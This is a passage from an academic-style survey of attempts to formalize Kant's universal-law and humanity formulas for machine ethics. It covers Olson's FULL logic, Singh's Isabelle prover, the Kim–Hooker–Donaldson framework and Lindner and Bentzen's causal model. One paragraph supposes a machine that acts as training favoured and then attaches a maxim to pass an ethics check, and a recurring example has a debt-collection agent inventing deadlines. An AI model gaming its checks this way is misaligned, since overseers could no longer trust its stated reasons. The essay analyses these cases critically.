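Powers saw nonmonotonic inference as both a resource and a challenge for his proposal. According to McDonald, Powers used suicide as his example. Kant's argument that suicide from self-love fails the test relies on a further claim, that the purpose of self-love is to further life. Principles like this hold generally but have exceptions. Even Kant might allow someone to die to save the people they love. Powers doubted that anyone could state such principles in a form a machine could compute.

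Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Before applying a default, the machine must check that nothing it knows rules out the conclusion. No general procedure can always complete this check in full first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" and "some". Programmers can avoid this problem by using more restricted languages, and researchers have since written Kantian rules in one of them, answer set programming.

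Deciding which exceptions to include is harder. Suppose the man wants the loan for his daughter's operation. Under one default rule, false promises are wrong, and under another, parents should save their children. A default logic may then allow two sets of conclusions, one for each rule, without favouring either. The programmer can resolve the conflict by ranking the rules. Kant would rank the ban on false promises first, as a perfect duty, but the logic would work just as well with the opposite ranking.

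### Fitting a maxim into a system

Under the coherency view, the machine checks whether a new maxim fits with the maxims it already has. Powers compared this to belief revision, the study of how a reasoner should change a set of beliefs when new information conflicts with it. The 2011 reprint cites Peter Gärdenfors's *Knowledge in Flux* (1988), a standard work on the subject. The usual advice is to give up as little as possible, starting with the least firmly held beliefs.

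The machine takes in a candidate maxim and a system of maxims and returns a revised system. Suppose its current maxims are to keep its promises and to ask for a loan when it is short of money. A candidate maxim of making false promises to get loans conflicts with the first. The machine could reject the candidate, accept it and drop the maxim of keeping promises, or keep both by adding an exception for lenders. Each choice leaves a consistent system.

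The standard theory of belief revision assumes that new information is correct and adjusts old beliefs to fit, which makes sense when a train timetable changes. Applied to maxims, it would accept the false promise and discard honesty. A Kantian machine would therefore have to be able to reject a new maxim, and it would need some ranking of the maxims it already had. It also couldn't use evidence to settle such conflicts, as it could with beliefs, because no observation would show whether to give up lying or honesty.

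Dyoub and colleagues describe Powers's idea as a bottom-up construction, in which the machine adds maxims to its system one at a time, and they find it unclear how the machine would do this. The first step is a particular problem because an empty system accepts any maxim that does not contradict itself, including the maxim of the false promise. Starting from that maxim, the machine could build a coherent system that permits fraud.

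### Whether the formula is empty

McDonald traces Powers's worry about vacuous tests to the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who thought that Kant's formula was an "empty formalism". A world without promises is not in itself a contradiction, so a maxim of making false promises fails the test only if we also assume a practice of lending and trust. A critic may suspect that whoever adds this assumption already believes that people should keep their promises.

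Powers took this charge seriously. Drawing on the philosophers John Silber, John Rawls and Onora O'Neill, he pointed out that Kant seems to add further principles to the formula when he applies it. Powers suggested that a plausible Kantian ethics might need them.

The added rules answer the critic in the case of the false promise, because the two facts about lenders have no moral content. A liar could accept both, and they would still contradict his plan. The suicide case is different because it relies on a claim about the purpose of self-love, which someone who doubts that suicide is wrong has little reason to accept. A machine given this claim would derive the prohibition on suicide from something very close to the prohibition itself.

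Purely factual additions can cause the opposite problem by making the test condemn too much. A commuter's maxim might be to leave home at six to avoid the traffic. If everyone did this, the roads would be full at six and the plan would fail, just as the liar's plan fails when everyone lies. But nobody thinks the commuter does anything wrong. One could tell the machine that the liar abuses other people's trust and the commuter does not. That distinction is surely right, but it is a moral distinction, which the test was supposed to provide.

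Kantians can reply that some of the extra premises concern rationality, not morality. One is that whoever wills an end also wills the means they know to be necessary. Kant's case against never helping anyone relies on what people can rationally will, given that they will need help themselves. This reply is good, but it means that the machine needs a theory of rational willing as well as a check for contradictions, and it doesn't justify the claim about self-love.

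Powers wanted a machine that was ethical in itself. A firm that wants an honest automated debt collector can program in a rule against lying, and that may be enough for an engineer, but the moral judgment is then the programmer's.

### What Powers left open

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) noted that Powers's article gave no details of a formalization or a program. They concluded that formalizing the universal-law formula was still an open problem. Others, including Singh, have since written logics for it.

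He also did not explain how a machine comes to have a maxim. The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes the procedure that recent Kantians use, and its first step is "Identify the maxim of the action". Powers's consistency test assumes this step is already done.

The test's result depends heavily on the missing step, translating a real situation into a maxim. The email with the invented deadline fails if its maxim is "when a debtor is slow, I will invent a deadline to get the money sooner", but passes if the maxim is "when a debtor is slow, I will mention a date to get the money sooner". Irrelevant details can also make a maxim pass. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", which so few people could act on that trust would survive. To exclude it, the machine would need a way to identify which circumstances matter morally. Singh still listed this translation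 step as an open problem in 2022.

Even a well-worded maxim might not be the one the machine acts on. Designers could make the test affect what the machine does by blocking every action until its maxim has passed. But the machine might still select an email because training had favoured emails of that kind, then attach a maxim to get it through the test. In that case, we would learn little about the agent from the fact that the maxim passed.

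Powers (2011) later made a more modest proposal in *Adaptation of Programmed Constraints*, which was to add constraints step by step as computers gain new morally relevant abilities, and argued that this could bypass broader questions about their intelligence and autonomy. Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, also bypasses maxims, by turning to Kant's theory of law, whose duties concern only outward conduct. For example, someone who pays a debt for fear of being sued still fulfils the legal duty to pay. On either approach, a programmer could forbid the debt-collection agent to state deadlines that are not in the file, without first finding out whether the agent has a maxim.

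## Logics that test a maxim by universalizing it

Powers described a machine that would run Kant's universal-law test, but he did not write the logic for it. Several researchers have since done so, and a computer can now derive a prohibition on lying from a few facts about trust. Each researcher first had to decide what kind of contradiction to look for.

### Three readings of "contradiction"

Korsgaard distinguishes three readings in the literature of how a maxim fails when universalized. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the action becomes inconceivable once everyone acts on the maxim. If nobody believes promises, there is no such thing as making one. On the teleological reading, a maxim fails if it conflicts with a natural purpose, such as the purpose Kant assigns to self-love in his argument against suicide. On the practical reading, which Korsgaard prefers, a maxim fails if the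 action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on the maxim. A man who needs a loan could still say "I promise", but the words would not get him any money.

The practical reading has become popular with programmers mainly because it can rule out violent maxims. Promising depends on a convention that universal lying would destroy, but killing depends on no such convention. Singh gives the example of a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. A world in which all mothers did this is conceivable, so the logical reading seems to let the maxim pass. The maxim fails on the practical reading, because a mother who wants to sleep must want to be alive, and in such a world her own mother might have killed her as a baby. The verdict is right, but it seems odd that killing one's children should be wrong because of a danger to oneself.

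The practical reading also rules out some harmless maxims. A commuter who leaves home at six to avoid the traffic fails its test, because if everyone left at six, there would be traffic then. The two logics built on this reading, Olson's and Singh's, have no way to distinguish the commuter from the liar.

### Olson's proof about the false promise

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents a logic called FULL, short for Formula of the Universal Law Logic. Its main example is Karli, who wants money to travel and is thinking of promising to repay her friend Jan without meaning to. The logic has a basic statement, Does(Karli, falsePromise(Jan)), for Karli's making the promise, and three operators:

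- Causes(X, Y) means that doing or omitting X brings about Y.
- Wills(Karli, Y) means that Karli is aiming to make Y true.
- For(X, Y) means "I will do X in order to achieve Y", and this is how Olson represents a maxim.

Karli's maxim is therefore For(Does(Karli, falsePromise(Jan)), HasTravelMoney(Karli)).

A few rules give the operators their meaning. Anyone who acts on a maxim performs the action and wills the purpose, and the action is a cause of the purpose. Nobody wills both something and its opposite, whoever wills something wills everything that follows from it, and whoever wills anything must be alive.

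To universalize a maxim, the logic replaces names with variables. The agent's name, and any name in the purpose, becomes "every". A name that occurs only in the action becomes "some". Karli thus becomes everyone and Jan becomes someone or other:

∀x ( Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)) )

In English, the universalized maxim is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. A program can universalize a maxim mechanically, but it replaces only the names. The person who chose the predicate "has travel money", rather than "has money" or "has the fare to Samoa", has already decided how general the law will be.

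The proof needs three facts about the world:

- Somebody besides Karli wills to have travel money.
- Promising to repay gets a person travel money only if the other party believes the promise.
- People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

It then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that Karli wills the universal law. Somebody else wants travel money, so under this law somebody makes a false promise. Karli wills whatever follows from what she wills, so she wills a world that contains a false promise.
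2. In a world with false promises, nobody believes a promise to repay. Karli wills this too.
3. If nobody believes such promises, making one does not get anybody travel money. Karli's promise to Jan would be one of them, so she wills that it not get her the money.
4. Because her will is consistent, she does not will that the promise get her the money.
5. Now suppose that she also wills her own maxim. An action done for a purpose must be a cause of that purpose, so she does will that the promise get her the money.
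6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

None of the three facts is a moral claim, which is what Olson wanted. But the third is much too strong, and it spoils the demonstration by producing a contradiction without any universal law. It implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys everybody's trust, and Karli's maxim already includes making one. If she wills the maxim, she wills her false promise. The second and third facts then imply that she wills the promise to fail, while the rule for maxims implies that she wills it to succeed.

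Olson grants, following Powers, that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add quantifiers for "few" and "most". This seems like the right fix. If people believe promises as long as most borrowers keep them, Karli's one lie does no damage, and her plan fails only if her maxim becomes a universal law. The first fact would also have to change, because one other person in need of travel money could hardly ruin lending.

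Olson's murder case does not have this problem. Karli plans to kill Jan, the other candidate for a job, to be hired over her and hold the job securely. This time Jan's name occurs in the purpose, so the universal law is that everyone kills every rival for a job they want. Someone else wants the job too, so under this law that person kills Karli, and murder does not give her a secure hold on the job. The universal law is necessary here because Karli's killing Jan does not imply that anyone kills Karli.

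The maxim of never helping others, in order to have time for leisure, fails in another way. Olson assumes that everybody wants leisure and that nobody stays alive without some help. Under the universal law nobody helps Karli, so she wills a world in which she is dead, but she has to be alive to will anything. This contradiction, which does not involve leisure, is Kant's contradiction in the will, the source of the looser duties. Olson concludes that Karli must help somebody. The formula actually implies that she must help somebody in order to have leisure time, although Kant's duty to help has nothing to do with leisure. This happens because the logic turns "it is wrong to omit this for that purpose" into "it is obligatory to do this for that purpose".

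Olson also adopts the default that any maxim the system cannot prove permissible is impermissible. This default is less cautious than it sounds, because a maxim is permissible in FULL whenever no contradiction follows from it. A program without information about lenders and trust would therefore classify Karli's maxim as permissible.

The operator Wills represents intention poorly. An agent wills everything that follows from what she wills, so a pilot who bombs soldiers, knowing that the bombs will also hurt bystanders, wills the bystanders' injuries. The rule for maxims is also too strict if read literally, because it requires an action to cause its purpose. A debt collector who invented a deadline that the debtor ignored would not have acted on a maxim. Olson's explanation of the rule is milder, requiring only that a rational agent believe the action to be a cause, and a later version could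 presumably use that condition. Neither problem affects the verdict on Karli, but both would matter to anyone using FULL to find out whether a machine has a maxim.

### Singh's theorem prover

Singh's 2022 system was an early attempt to test maxims by universalizing them. It ran in Isabelle, an interactive theorem prover, which is a program that checks proofs and can search for them. Singh took an existing logic of obligation, in which duties hold relative to a context, and added Kant's formula as an axiom in about 100 lines of code.

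A maxim in this system consists of a circumstance, an act and a goal, as Kantians usually hold. A maxim is effective if its goal comes about when the agent wills the maxim and not otherwise. Acting on a maxim is wrong if the maxim would stop being effective once everyone willed it. Olson, who builds on Singh's work, replaced this matching of act and goal with a law that the act causes the goal.

Singh defines willing a maxim as performing the act wherever the circumstances hold, whatever the goal. Kant's honest merchant and his prudent one charge the same price in the same circumstances, so by this definition each wills the other's maxim. Likewise, a billing program that always sends letter B on the sixtieth day wills both the maxim of sending it to get the firm paid and the maxim of sending it to annoy the debtor. The definition does little harm in a tool for testing maxims that people supply,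 but it removes the difference between having a maxim and behaving regularly.

Singh found that the rule was inconsistent unless it applied only to "well-formed" maxims, whose circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. An example of a badly formed maxim is "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." In rough outline, everyone wills this maxim automatically, since everyone who is eating breakfast is eating breakfast. But people sometimes skip breakfast, so the goal does not always come about, and the maxim counts as ineffective. The rule then produces a duty not to eat breakfast when one is already eating it. Nobody could fulfil that duty, which contradicts the underlying logic's principle that "ought" implies "can". Singh thinks the restriction has some philosophical interest, because a principle of doing X when one is doing X could not guide anyone's action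 and so is not really a maxim.

The system's best result distinguishes lies from jokes. Both are statements the speaker knows to be false, but only a lie needs to be believed to achieve its goal. Singh added one fact about trust, that nobody believes a given falsehood if everyone utters it. The theorem prover Isabelle then proved that lying is wrong and joking is permissible. A rule about actions alone, such as "never say what is false", would need an exception for jokes.

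Singh also tested the problem of the murderer at the door. Bill, who is hiding his plan to kill Sara, comes to the house where she is staying and asks for her. Korsgaard argued that one may lie to him because he is deceiving the person who answers. Isabelle proved that the lie is permissible, but Singh notes in a code comment that the proof did not use the common-sense assumptions taken from Korsgaard. The lie was permitted because those assumptions were too weak to prohibit it, so the verdict agrees with Korsgaard's but does not depend on her argument.

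Singh drew up eight tests of whether a formalization is faithful to Kant. The tests cover, among other things, whether duties can conflict, whether a duty that binds one person binds everyone, and whether the system can condemn both breaches of convention and plain violence. Singh's version passed all eight, which was to be expected because Singh checked it against the tests while building it. A formalization that Moshe Kroy published in 1976 passed two, and the unmodified logic passed none. The tests do show that Kroy's version fell short because it evaluated acts and had no representation of maxims.

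### Plans that a designer can justify

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) uses logic to derive a statement that must be true if an action is to be ethical, and surveys or machine learning to determine whether it is true. The paper evaluates "action plans", which consist of an action and the conditions that the agent regards as justifying it. A shoplifter's plan might be "If I want an item on display and can get away with stealing it, I will steal it."

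Their generalization principle is a version of the universal-law test. A plan with conditions C and action A passes, for an agent a, only if this is true:

◇ₐ P( ∀x ( C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) ) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The arrow means that the agent takes the conditions to justify the action, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". The agent must therefore be able to rationally believe that everyone could have the plan while its conditions still held and the agent carried it out. The shoplifter cannot believe this, because if everyone stole on these grounds, shops would lock their goods away, and the shoplifter could no longer meet the condition of being able to get away with it. Whether shops would do so is a factual question, and Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners. They apply the same test to an ambulance that uses its siren on every trip, and the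 plan fails the test if other drivers would come to ignore sirens.

The framework's autonomy principle, rooted in the Formula of Humanity, forbids plans that the agent must believe to be inconsistent with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Two plans are consistent if both actions could take place or if the conditions for the two plans could not both hold. Suppose a woman plans to cross the street to a bus stop if no cars are coming. She steps out without noticing a car, and a stranger pulls her back. He has used force but has not interfered with her plan, because she planned to cross only if no cars were coming. A utilitarian principle also requires the agent to choose, from the actions that pass these two tests, one that it can rationally believe will produce the most utility.

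The autonomy principle handles deception poorly. Kim and colleagues discuss a driver who brakes hard with another car close behind, and they count the two drivers' plans as consistent because the second driver might avoid a crash, even if this is improbable. By that standard, the email with the invented deadline is consistent with the debtor's plan to pay her rent, since she might have ignored it. The generalization principle rules out the email, but the principle meant to protect people's autonomy does not, even though Kant used this kind of case to explain what it is to use someone merely as a means.

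### McDonald's objections

McDonald's 2022 paper is a reply to this framework. Some of his objections concern what machines can do, and others would apply no matter how capable the machine was.

McDonald argued that a machine applying the generalization principle would have to judge what it is rational to believe, which requires some conception of belief and rationality. It would need to understand enough psychology to tell which conditions an agent takes to justify an action. It would also need a kind of imagination to conceive of a world in which everyone acted on the same plan. He thought this went far beyond the pattern recognition that neural networks were good at, and might require general intelligence.

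Later systems have made these doubts obsolete. Current language models can work out what would happen if every ambulance used its siren on every trip, and can explain what a shopkeeper would reasonably believe about thieves. The objection was also a little unfair. An earlier version of the proposal, Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, left the human programmer to apply the principles, partly because they depend on what it is rational for the programmer to believe.

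McDonald also objects, on grounds unrelated to ability, that the autonomy principle forbids too much. Two guests at a wine and cheese party both want the last slice of brie, and the one who reaches the table first takes it. Their plans conflict, but the quicker guest has done nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues, who allow for implied consent, could reply that people at parties generally accept that food goes to whoever gets there first. Alternatively, each guest's plan might be "if I reach the slice first, I will take it". The conditions of those two plans cannot both hold, so the plans are consistent. Both replies seem reasonable, but the second works only if the plans are reworded.

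McDonald also points out that Kim and colleagues test only whether people could act on a plan in a world where everyone had it, not whether anyone could rationally will such a world. Their generalization principle therefore doesn't condemn a plan of ignoring people in need. Olson's treatment of never helping others shows that a logic can fill this gap, at least in outline.

McDonald's main objection is that the framework gives too little weight to the Formula of Humanity. In one of his examples, everyone who owns a self-driving car has agreed that, when a crash is unavoidable, the car may veer into pedestrians if they are fewer than the passengers. He argues that all three principles allow this and that it is still wrong, because it treats the pedestrians merely as a means to saving the passengers. It probably is wrong, but his explanation is doubtful. Unless hitting the pedestrians is what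 stops the car, they contribute nothing to the rescue. They are only in the way, like the spectator whom the usher shoves aside at the balcony, and on most accounts of using a person, the car's designers have not used them.

The philosopher's own example is open to this challenge, which supports his broader point that telling mere use from use takes ethical insight that the descriptive facts alone do not supply. His objection is partly about ability, and that part has weakened because a language model can apply Kleingeld's or Fahmy's account to a new case when asked. But philosophers still disagree about which account is correct, and a more capable classifier would not settle that by reproducing the judgments of people who disagree. Researchers who put the Formula of Humanity into causal models had to choose a definition of mere use before they could compute anything.

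### Who writes the maxim

As in Powers's proposal, somebody has to describe the action before any of these tests can begin. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe complained in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) that Kant had overlooked this step. She wrote that his test of maxims is "useless without stipulations" about which descriptions of an action are relevant. She thought Kant was so strict about lying that it never occurred to him that anyone could relevantly describe a lie as anything but a lie.

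Olson illustrates the problem with the murder case. When Karli kills Jan, she "destroys a collection of cells". Suppose her maxim describes the action that way. The cells occur only in the action, so universalizing turns them into some unspecified collection of cells, and the law is that everyone who wants a job over a rival destroys some cells. People can do that by scratching an itch, so nobody has to kill Karli under this law. No contradiction follows, and the maxim may pass. Olson calls this a sincere limitation and accepts that choosing the proper description probably takes moral judgment, which the logic was supposed to make unnecessary.

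A bad description of a maxim can also make a permissible act fail the test. Singh mentions critics who consider a man who marries another man because he wants to share his life with him. They take his maxim to be that men should marry men, and object that universalizing it would end sexual reproduction. Kantians reply that the man's real maxim is to marry the person he loves, which passes the test. Recognizing this as the better description requires knowing why people marry.

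Researchers have tried to limit an agent's freedom to choose a convenient description of a maxim. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims altogether, so that nobody can add "when my name is John Doe" to get a lie through the test. As a result, the logic cannot separately represent circumstances that do matter, such as the lender's having cancelled the debt. Hooker and Kim keep the conditions but require each plan to be as general as it can be while still describing the agent's reasoning. For example, an ambulance driver might turn on the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. He might describe his plan as using the siren for appointments with his boss in heavy traffic, a situation so rare that universal abuse would change nothing. But if he would also use the siren when late to collect his children, his real plan is to use it whenever being on time is really important,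 and that plan fails the test.

This is a good test, and it depends less on moral intuition than the alternatives because it relies on what the agent would do in other cases. One could vary the debt-collection agent's situation in similar ways and see when it invents deadlines. This would show how general the behaviour is, but not whether the agent has a reason for it. Hooker and Kim assume an agent with reasons, and they say explicitly that this agent is the human programmer. Kim and colleagues likewise name the software's designer as the agent in the case of a self-driving ambulance.

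Olson and Singh do not specify where the maxim comes from. Olson assumes that some process has already formulated it. Singh leaves unbuilt an "input parser" that would translate situations into maxims, and suggests that machine learning might one day do this. A language model could do much of that translation now, but it would be describing an action, as a person does when typing Karli's maxim into the system. A description can be accurate without being a principle on which anyone acts. The program that runs the logic does not need to will anything. It can prove that Karli must not deceive Jan without adopting Karli's maxim, just as a student can work through the same proof in an exam.

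## A causal model that tests whether a person is used merely as a means

A computer can run the logics for the Formula of Universal Law only after someone gives it a maxim. In 2018 Lindner and Bentzen formalized the Formula of Humanity in a way that needs no maxim. The user describes what an action causes, whom it affects and which results the agent intends. A program then works out whether the action treats anyone merely as a means.

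They meant the model to be useful for machine ethics and do not claim that it interprets Kant correctly. Their version of the formula requires any action that treats someone as a means to also treat that person as an end.

### What goes into the model

In one of their examples, Bob gives Alice flowers. Alice is thrilled, and Celia is happy when she sees this. Bob's goal is to make Celia happy, and Alice's happiness is not part of it. A "Kantian causal agency model" of this case has these parts:

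- Actions: here only *give_flowers*. In any situation, exactly one action takes place.
- Background conditions: facts that the action does not change, such as whether the bulb is broken when someone presses a light switch. The flowers case has none.
- Consequences: *alice_happy* and *celia_happy*, each of which is either true or false.
- Causal equations: *alice_happy := give_flowers* and *celia_happy := alice_happy*. Alice is happy if Bob gives her flowers, and Celia is happy if Alice is.
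- Persons: Bob, Alice and Celia. The list should include the agent.
- Effects on persons: *alice_happy* is good for Alice, and *celia_happy* is good for Celia. Each entry is a plus or a minus, with no amounts.
- Goals: a set of consequences for each action. For *give_flowers* the set is {*celia_happy*}.

The model represents what the agent considers possible, so only effects the agent knows about count. Lindner and Bentzen remark that if a reader feels affected by their paper, they have not used her as a means. By the same reasoning, Kleingeld's woman at the festival would not be using the man, because a model of her beliefs would contain a bag and no man.

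### The definitions

The definitions use "but-for" causation, in which v causes g, written v ⇝ g, if both are true and g would have been false had v been false. Lindner and Bentzen write v ▷₊ p when v affects person p positively, v ▷₋ p when it affects p negatively, and v ▷ p when it does either.

An action treats p as an end if at least one of its goals is good for p and none of its goals is bad for p:

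End(p): ∃g ( Goal(g) ∧ g ▷₊ p ) ∧ ∀g ( Goal(g) → ¬(g ▷₋ p) )

They give two definitions of treating someone as a means. Under Reading 1, an action a treats p as a means if something on the way to a goal affects p:

Means₁(p): ∃v ( a ⇝ v ∧ v ▷ p ∧ ∃g ( v ⇝ g ∧ Goal(g) ) )

Here v can be the action itself or something the action causes, and it may be good or bad for p. Reading 2 leaves out the goal, so it is enough that the action, or anything it causes, affects p:

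Means₂(p): ∃v ( a ⇝ v ∧ v ▷ p )

Lindner and Bentzen call v a "direct consequence" of the action, even when many causal steps separate the two. For example, they count Celia's happiness as a direct consequence of giving Alice flowers.

An action is permissible if it treats as an end everyone whom it treats as a means:

∀p ( Means(p) → End(p) )

The two readings disagree about the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever and diverts it towards one. As Lindner and Bentzen explain, pulling the lever is permissible under Reading 1. The death of the one does not help to save the five, who would be just as safe if that person survived. Reading 2 forbids pulling the lever, because doing so affects the one person badly and no goal benefits that person.

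They think Reading 1 is closer to the ordinary meaning of treating someone as a means, while Reading 2 may be closer to what some people expect of Kantian ethics. They leave the choice to the modeller. Reading 1 is surely the better account of use, because under Reading 2 a pilot who bombs soldiers treats the bystanders as means just by knowingly hurting them.

### The flowers

Giving Alice flowers makes her happy, which is good for her, and her happiness makes Celia happy, which is Bob's only goal. Bob's action therefore treats Alice as a means under both readings. It does not also treat her as an end, because Celia's happiness does not affect Alice in the model, so the action is forbidden.

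In a second version, Lindner and Bentzen add *alice_happy* to the set of goals. One of Bob's goals is now good for Alice and none is bad for her, so the action treats her as an end and is permissible. Bob buys the same flowers and both women are as happy as before, so the two versions differ only in his goals.

Lindner and Bentzen present the first verdict as distinctive of Kant's principle because it forbids an action that harms nobody and pleases everyone it affects. Utilitarianism and the principle of double effect would both permit the gift, although double effect never allows harm as a means, only as a side effect. A Kantian should welcome a test whose verdict can change when only the agent's goals change, since Kant's honest and prudent merchants also behave identically but have different motives.

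The verdict is more doubtful. Suppose Bob tells Alice beforehand what the flowers are for, and she gladly agrees. The model still forbids the gift unless her happiness is among his goals, whereas her consent would matter on most philosophical accounts of mere use. If the original case seems objectionable, that may be because Alice thinks the flowers are meant for her, and the model does not represent her beliefs.

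Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that their principle is demanding. It requires a taxi passenger's goals to include the driver earning money, and the goals of someone fighting off a would-be murderer to include keeping the attacker out of jail. On most accounts of mere use, a passenger who pays the fare and never thinks about the driver's income does nothing wrong. The model is so strict because it equates treating people as ends with aiming to benefit them, whereas Kant means that a person is an end in the sense of something one must not act against.

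### The false promise

Bob borrows $100 from Alice, intending to keep it forever. The model has one action, *borrow*, and one consequence, Bob keeping the money, which is also his goal. Both are good for Bob and bad for Alice. Borrowing affects Alice and brings about the goal, so it treats her as a means under both readings. It fails both conditions for treating her as an end, because no goal benefits her and Bob's goal harms her, so the action is forbidden, as Kant would want.

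But the model doesn't represent the promise, because it has no variable for what Bob tells Alice or what she believes. If Bob took $100 from her purse, the equations, effects and goal could be the same. The model replaces Kant's objection that the lender cannot share the borrower's end with the objection that the end is bad for her.

This substitution matters when a lie also does its victim some good. Lindner and Bentzen do not discuss the invented deadline, but their definitions can be applied to it. Suppose the email makes the debtor believe the deadline is real, and this belief is bad for her and makes her pay. Her payment brings the firm its money, leaves her short of rent, and clears her debt. Under their definitions, if the agent's only goal is the firm's money, the email treats her merely as a means and is forbidden.

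If the agent's goals also include clearing the debtor's debt, and the model records this as good for her, the email becomes permissible under both readings. The missing rent makes no difference because it is not a goal. The email is permissible even though the agent tells the same lie and nobody has asked the debtor whether she agrees.

### A system with no goals

A hand-written billing program may have no goals. The following derivation of what the definitions imply for such a program is not Lindner and Bentzen's. It assumes that the goal set is empty for every action.

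1. If the set is empty, Goal(g) is false for every g.
2. Treating p as an end requires at least one goal that is good for p. The system therefore treats nobody as an end.
3. Treating p as a means under Reading 1 requires something that affects p and causes a goal. With no goals to cause, the system treats nobody as a means.
4. The permissibility rule only restricts what may happen to people whom an action treats as means. Under Reading 1 there are none, so every action is permissible.
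5. Reading 2 does not mention goals. The system treats as a means everyone affected by its action or by anything the action causes.
6. It treats none of these people as an end, by step 2. Under Reading 2, every action that affects anyone is therefore forbidden, whether the effect is good or bad.

Reading 1 allows the billing program to send any letter, including one that threatens the debtor with prison, while Reading 2 forbids even a letter that cancels her debt.

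One of Lindner and Bentzen's own examples provides a check. Alice is drowning, and Bob can rescue her or refrain. They give *refrain* an empty goal set and find it permissible under both readings. Under Reading 1 this follows from step 4. Under Reading 2 it follows because, in their model, refraining causes nothing that affects Alice. Their equation is *drown := accident ∧ ¬rescue*, so the causes of her drowning are the accident and the lack of a rescue, and the variable *refrain* is not among them.

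A modeller could just as well have written *drown := accident ∧ refrain*. Since Bob must do exactly one of the two actions, Alice drowns in the same circumstances under either equation. But the second equation makes refraining a but-for cause of her drowning, so Reading 2 forbids refraining. How the modeller represents the causes can therefore affect the verdict as much as the choice of goals.

Suppose next that a lifeguard robot has no goals, so that the set for *rescue* is empty too. With the original equation, Reading 2 permits the robot to watch Alice drown but forbids it to rescue her, because a rescue would affect her without treating her as an end. Reading 1 permits both.

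To cover Kant's duty to help others, Lindner and Bentzen add a "meritorious principle", under which the agent should choose a permissible action whose goals benefit the most people. Under this principle, Bob should rescue Alice, because refraining has no goals that could benefit anyone. The principle doesn't help the robot choose, because all its actions score zero on this measure.

The result under Reading 1 agrees with Kleingeld's verdict on the billing program. But under this reading, any action by the program counts as "permissible", and an agent that took great care to treat people as ends could get the same result. Reading 2 avoids this by dropping the question of whether a person is used, but no useful machine could follow the resulting rule.

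### Who writes in the goals

When Bob gives Alice flowers, there is presumably a fact about what he wants, even if only Bob knows it. The modeller has to get this right, but can assume that Bob has goals. With a machine, the modeller may also have to decide whether it has goals at all.

A debt-collection system might learn from rewards to send frightening letters. One engineer might leave its goal set empty, reasoning that the reward mattered only during training. Another might list the firm's money as a goal. A third might add the debtor's freedom from debt, because the firm's mission statement mentions it. If the letter gets the debtor to pay, Reading 1 would make sending that same letter permissible under the first engineer's model, forbidden under the second's and permissible under the third's.

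The model takes an agent's set of goals as given, although researchers have ways to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. A goal in the set also doesn't have to affect what the agent does. If Alice's happiness were really one of Bob's goals, we would expect him to change his plan on learning that she was allergic to flowers, but the model only checks whether *alice_happy* is in the set.

The difficulty arises for human agents too. In Lindner and Bentzen's model of suicide, a man wants relief from pain, but they enter his death as the goal. They reason that death cannot benefit him because it destroys him, so the act treats him as a means and not as an end. Amputating a leg to survive is permissible because survival is good for the patient. The definitions equally allow relief from pain to be entered as the goal and counted as good for the man, which would make suicide permissible, contrary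 to Kant.

### Limits of the formalization

Lindner and Bentzen discuss an example from Kant that their model cannot handle. Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Kant thought people had a duty to develop their talents. In the model, Bob uses nobody by being lazy, and the goals of enjoying life and of making art both benefit him, so even the meritorious principle does not distinguish between them. Adding an audience that would enjoy his paintings would produce the right answer for the wrong reason, because Kant regarded this as a duty to oneself.

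They also note that but-for causation fails when there is more than one sufficient cause. In their example, someone shoots a person who is about to die of poison. The shot is not a but-for cause of the death because the victim would have died anyway. They refer readers to more sophisticated definitions by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern but say that their own examples do not need them.

If the gunman's only goal is the death of the victim, whom somebody else has already poisoned, then under Reading 1 his shot causes no goal. It therefore treats nobody as a means and is permissible. Reading 2 would still forbid the shooting, as long as the modeller recorded that being shot is bad for the victim. A better definition of cause should fix this problem, but it would not help with the choice of goals.

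### HERA and how people judge such robots

The model runs in HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library for robots that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel presented in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017). The library already covered utilitarianism, the principle of double effect and other ethical principles, and the team's robot, IMMANUEL, could explain its decisions to people. The Kantian principle requires a model to represent the persons an action affects, which the earlier causal models could not do.

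The user writes the model as a short text file, with one line for the goals, and specifies which action to consider. The program can then report whether the action treats a given person as a means or as an end, and whether it is permissible. The University of Edinburgh's course slides, *Machine Ethics*, include an exercise in which students program the false promise. piwheels' release page for the Python package, *ethics*, lists no releases after October 2019, so the package seems to have changed little since then.

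Lindner and Möllney (2019), in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments under Various Ethical Principles*, gave HERA a component that computes sufficient and necessary reasons for a verdict. It could help a user find out why the program forbade the flowers, but the reasons it computes explain only the program's verdict, not why a robot acted as it did.

Lindner and Bentzen planned to study whether people find Kantian reasoning appropriate for social robots, compared with other kinds of moral reasoning. No title in *Felix Lindner Publications*, which covers the years up to 2020, refers to that comparison, but the list includes related studies. In a pilot by Stellmach and Lindner (2018), *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, 80 people watched a video of a robot that explained a moral dilemma and its decision, sounding either certain or uncertain. Participants who did not already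 know the dilemma seemed to blame the uncertain robot more for the same action, while its uncertainty had less effect on how wrong they thought the action was. A second experiment, in Stellmach and Lindner's 2019 follow-up, suggested that this may be because people saw the uncertain robot as more humanlike.

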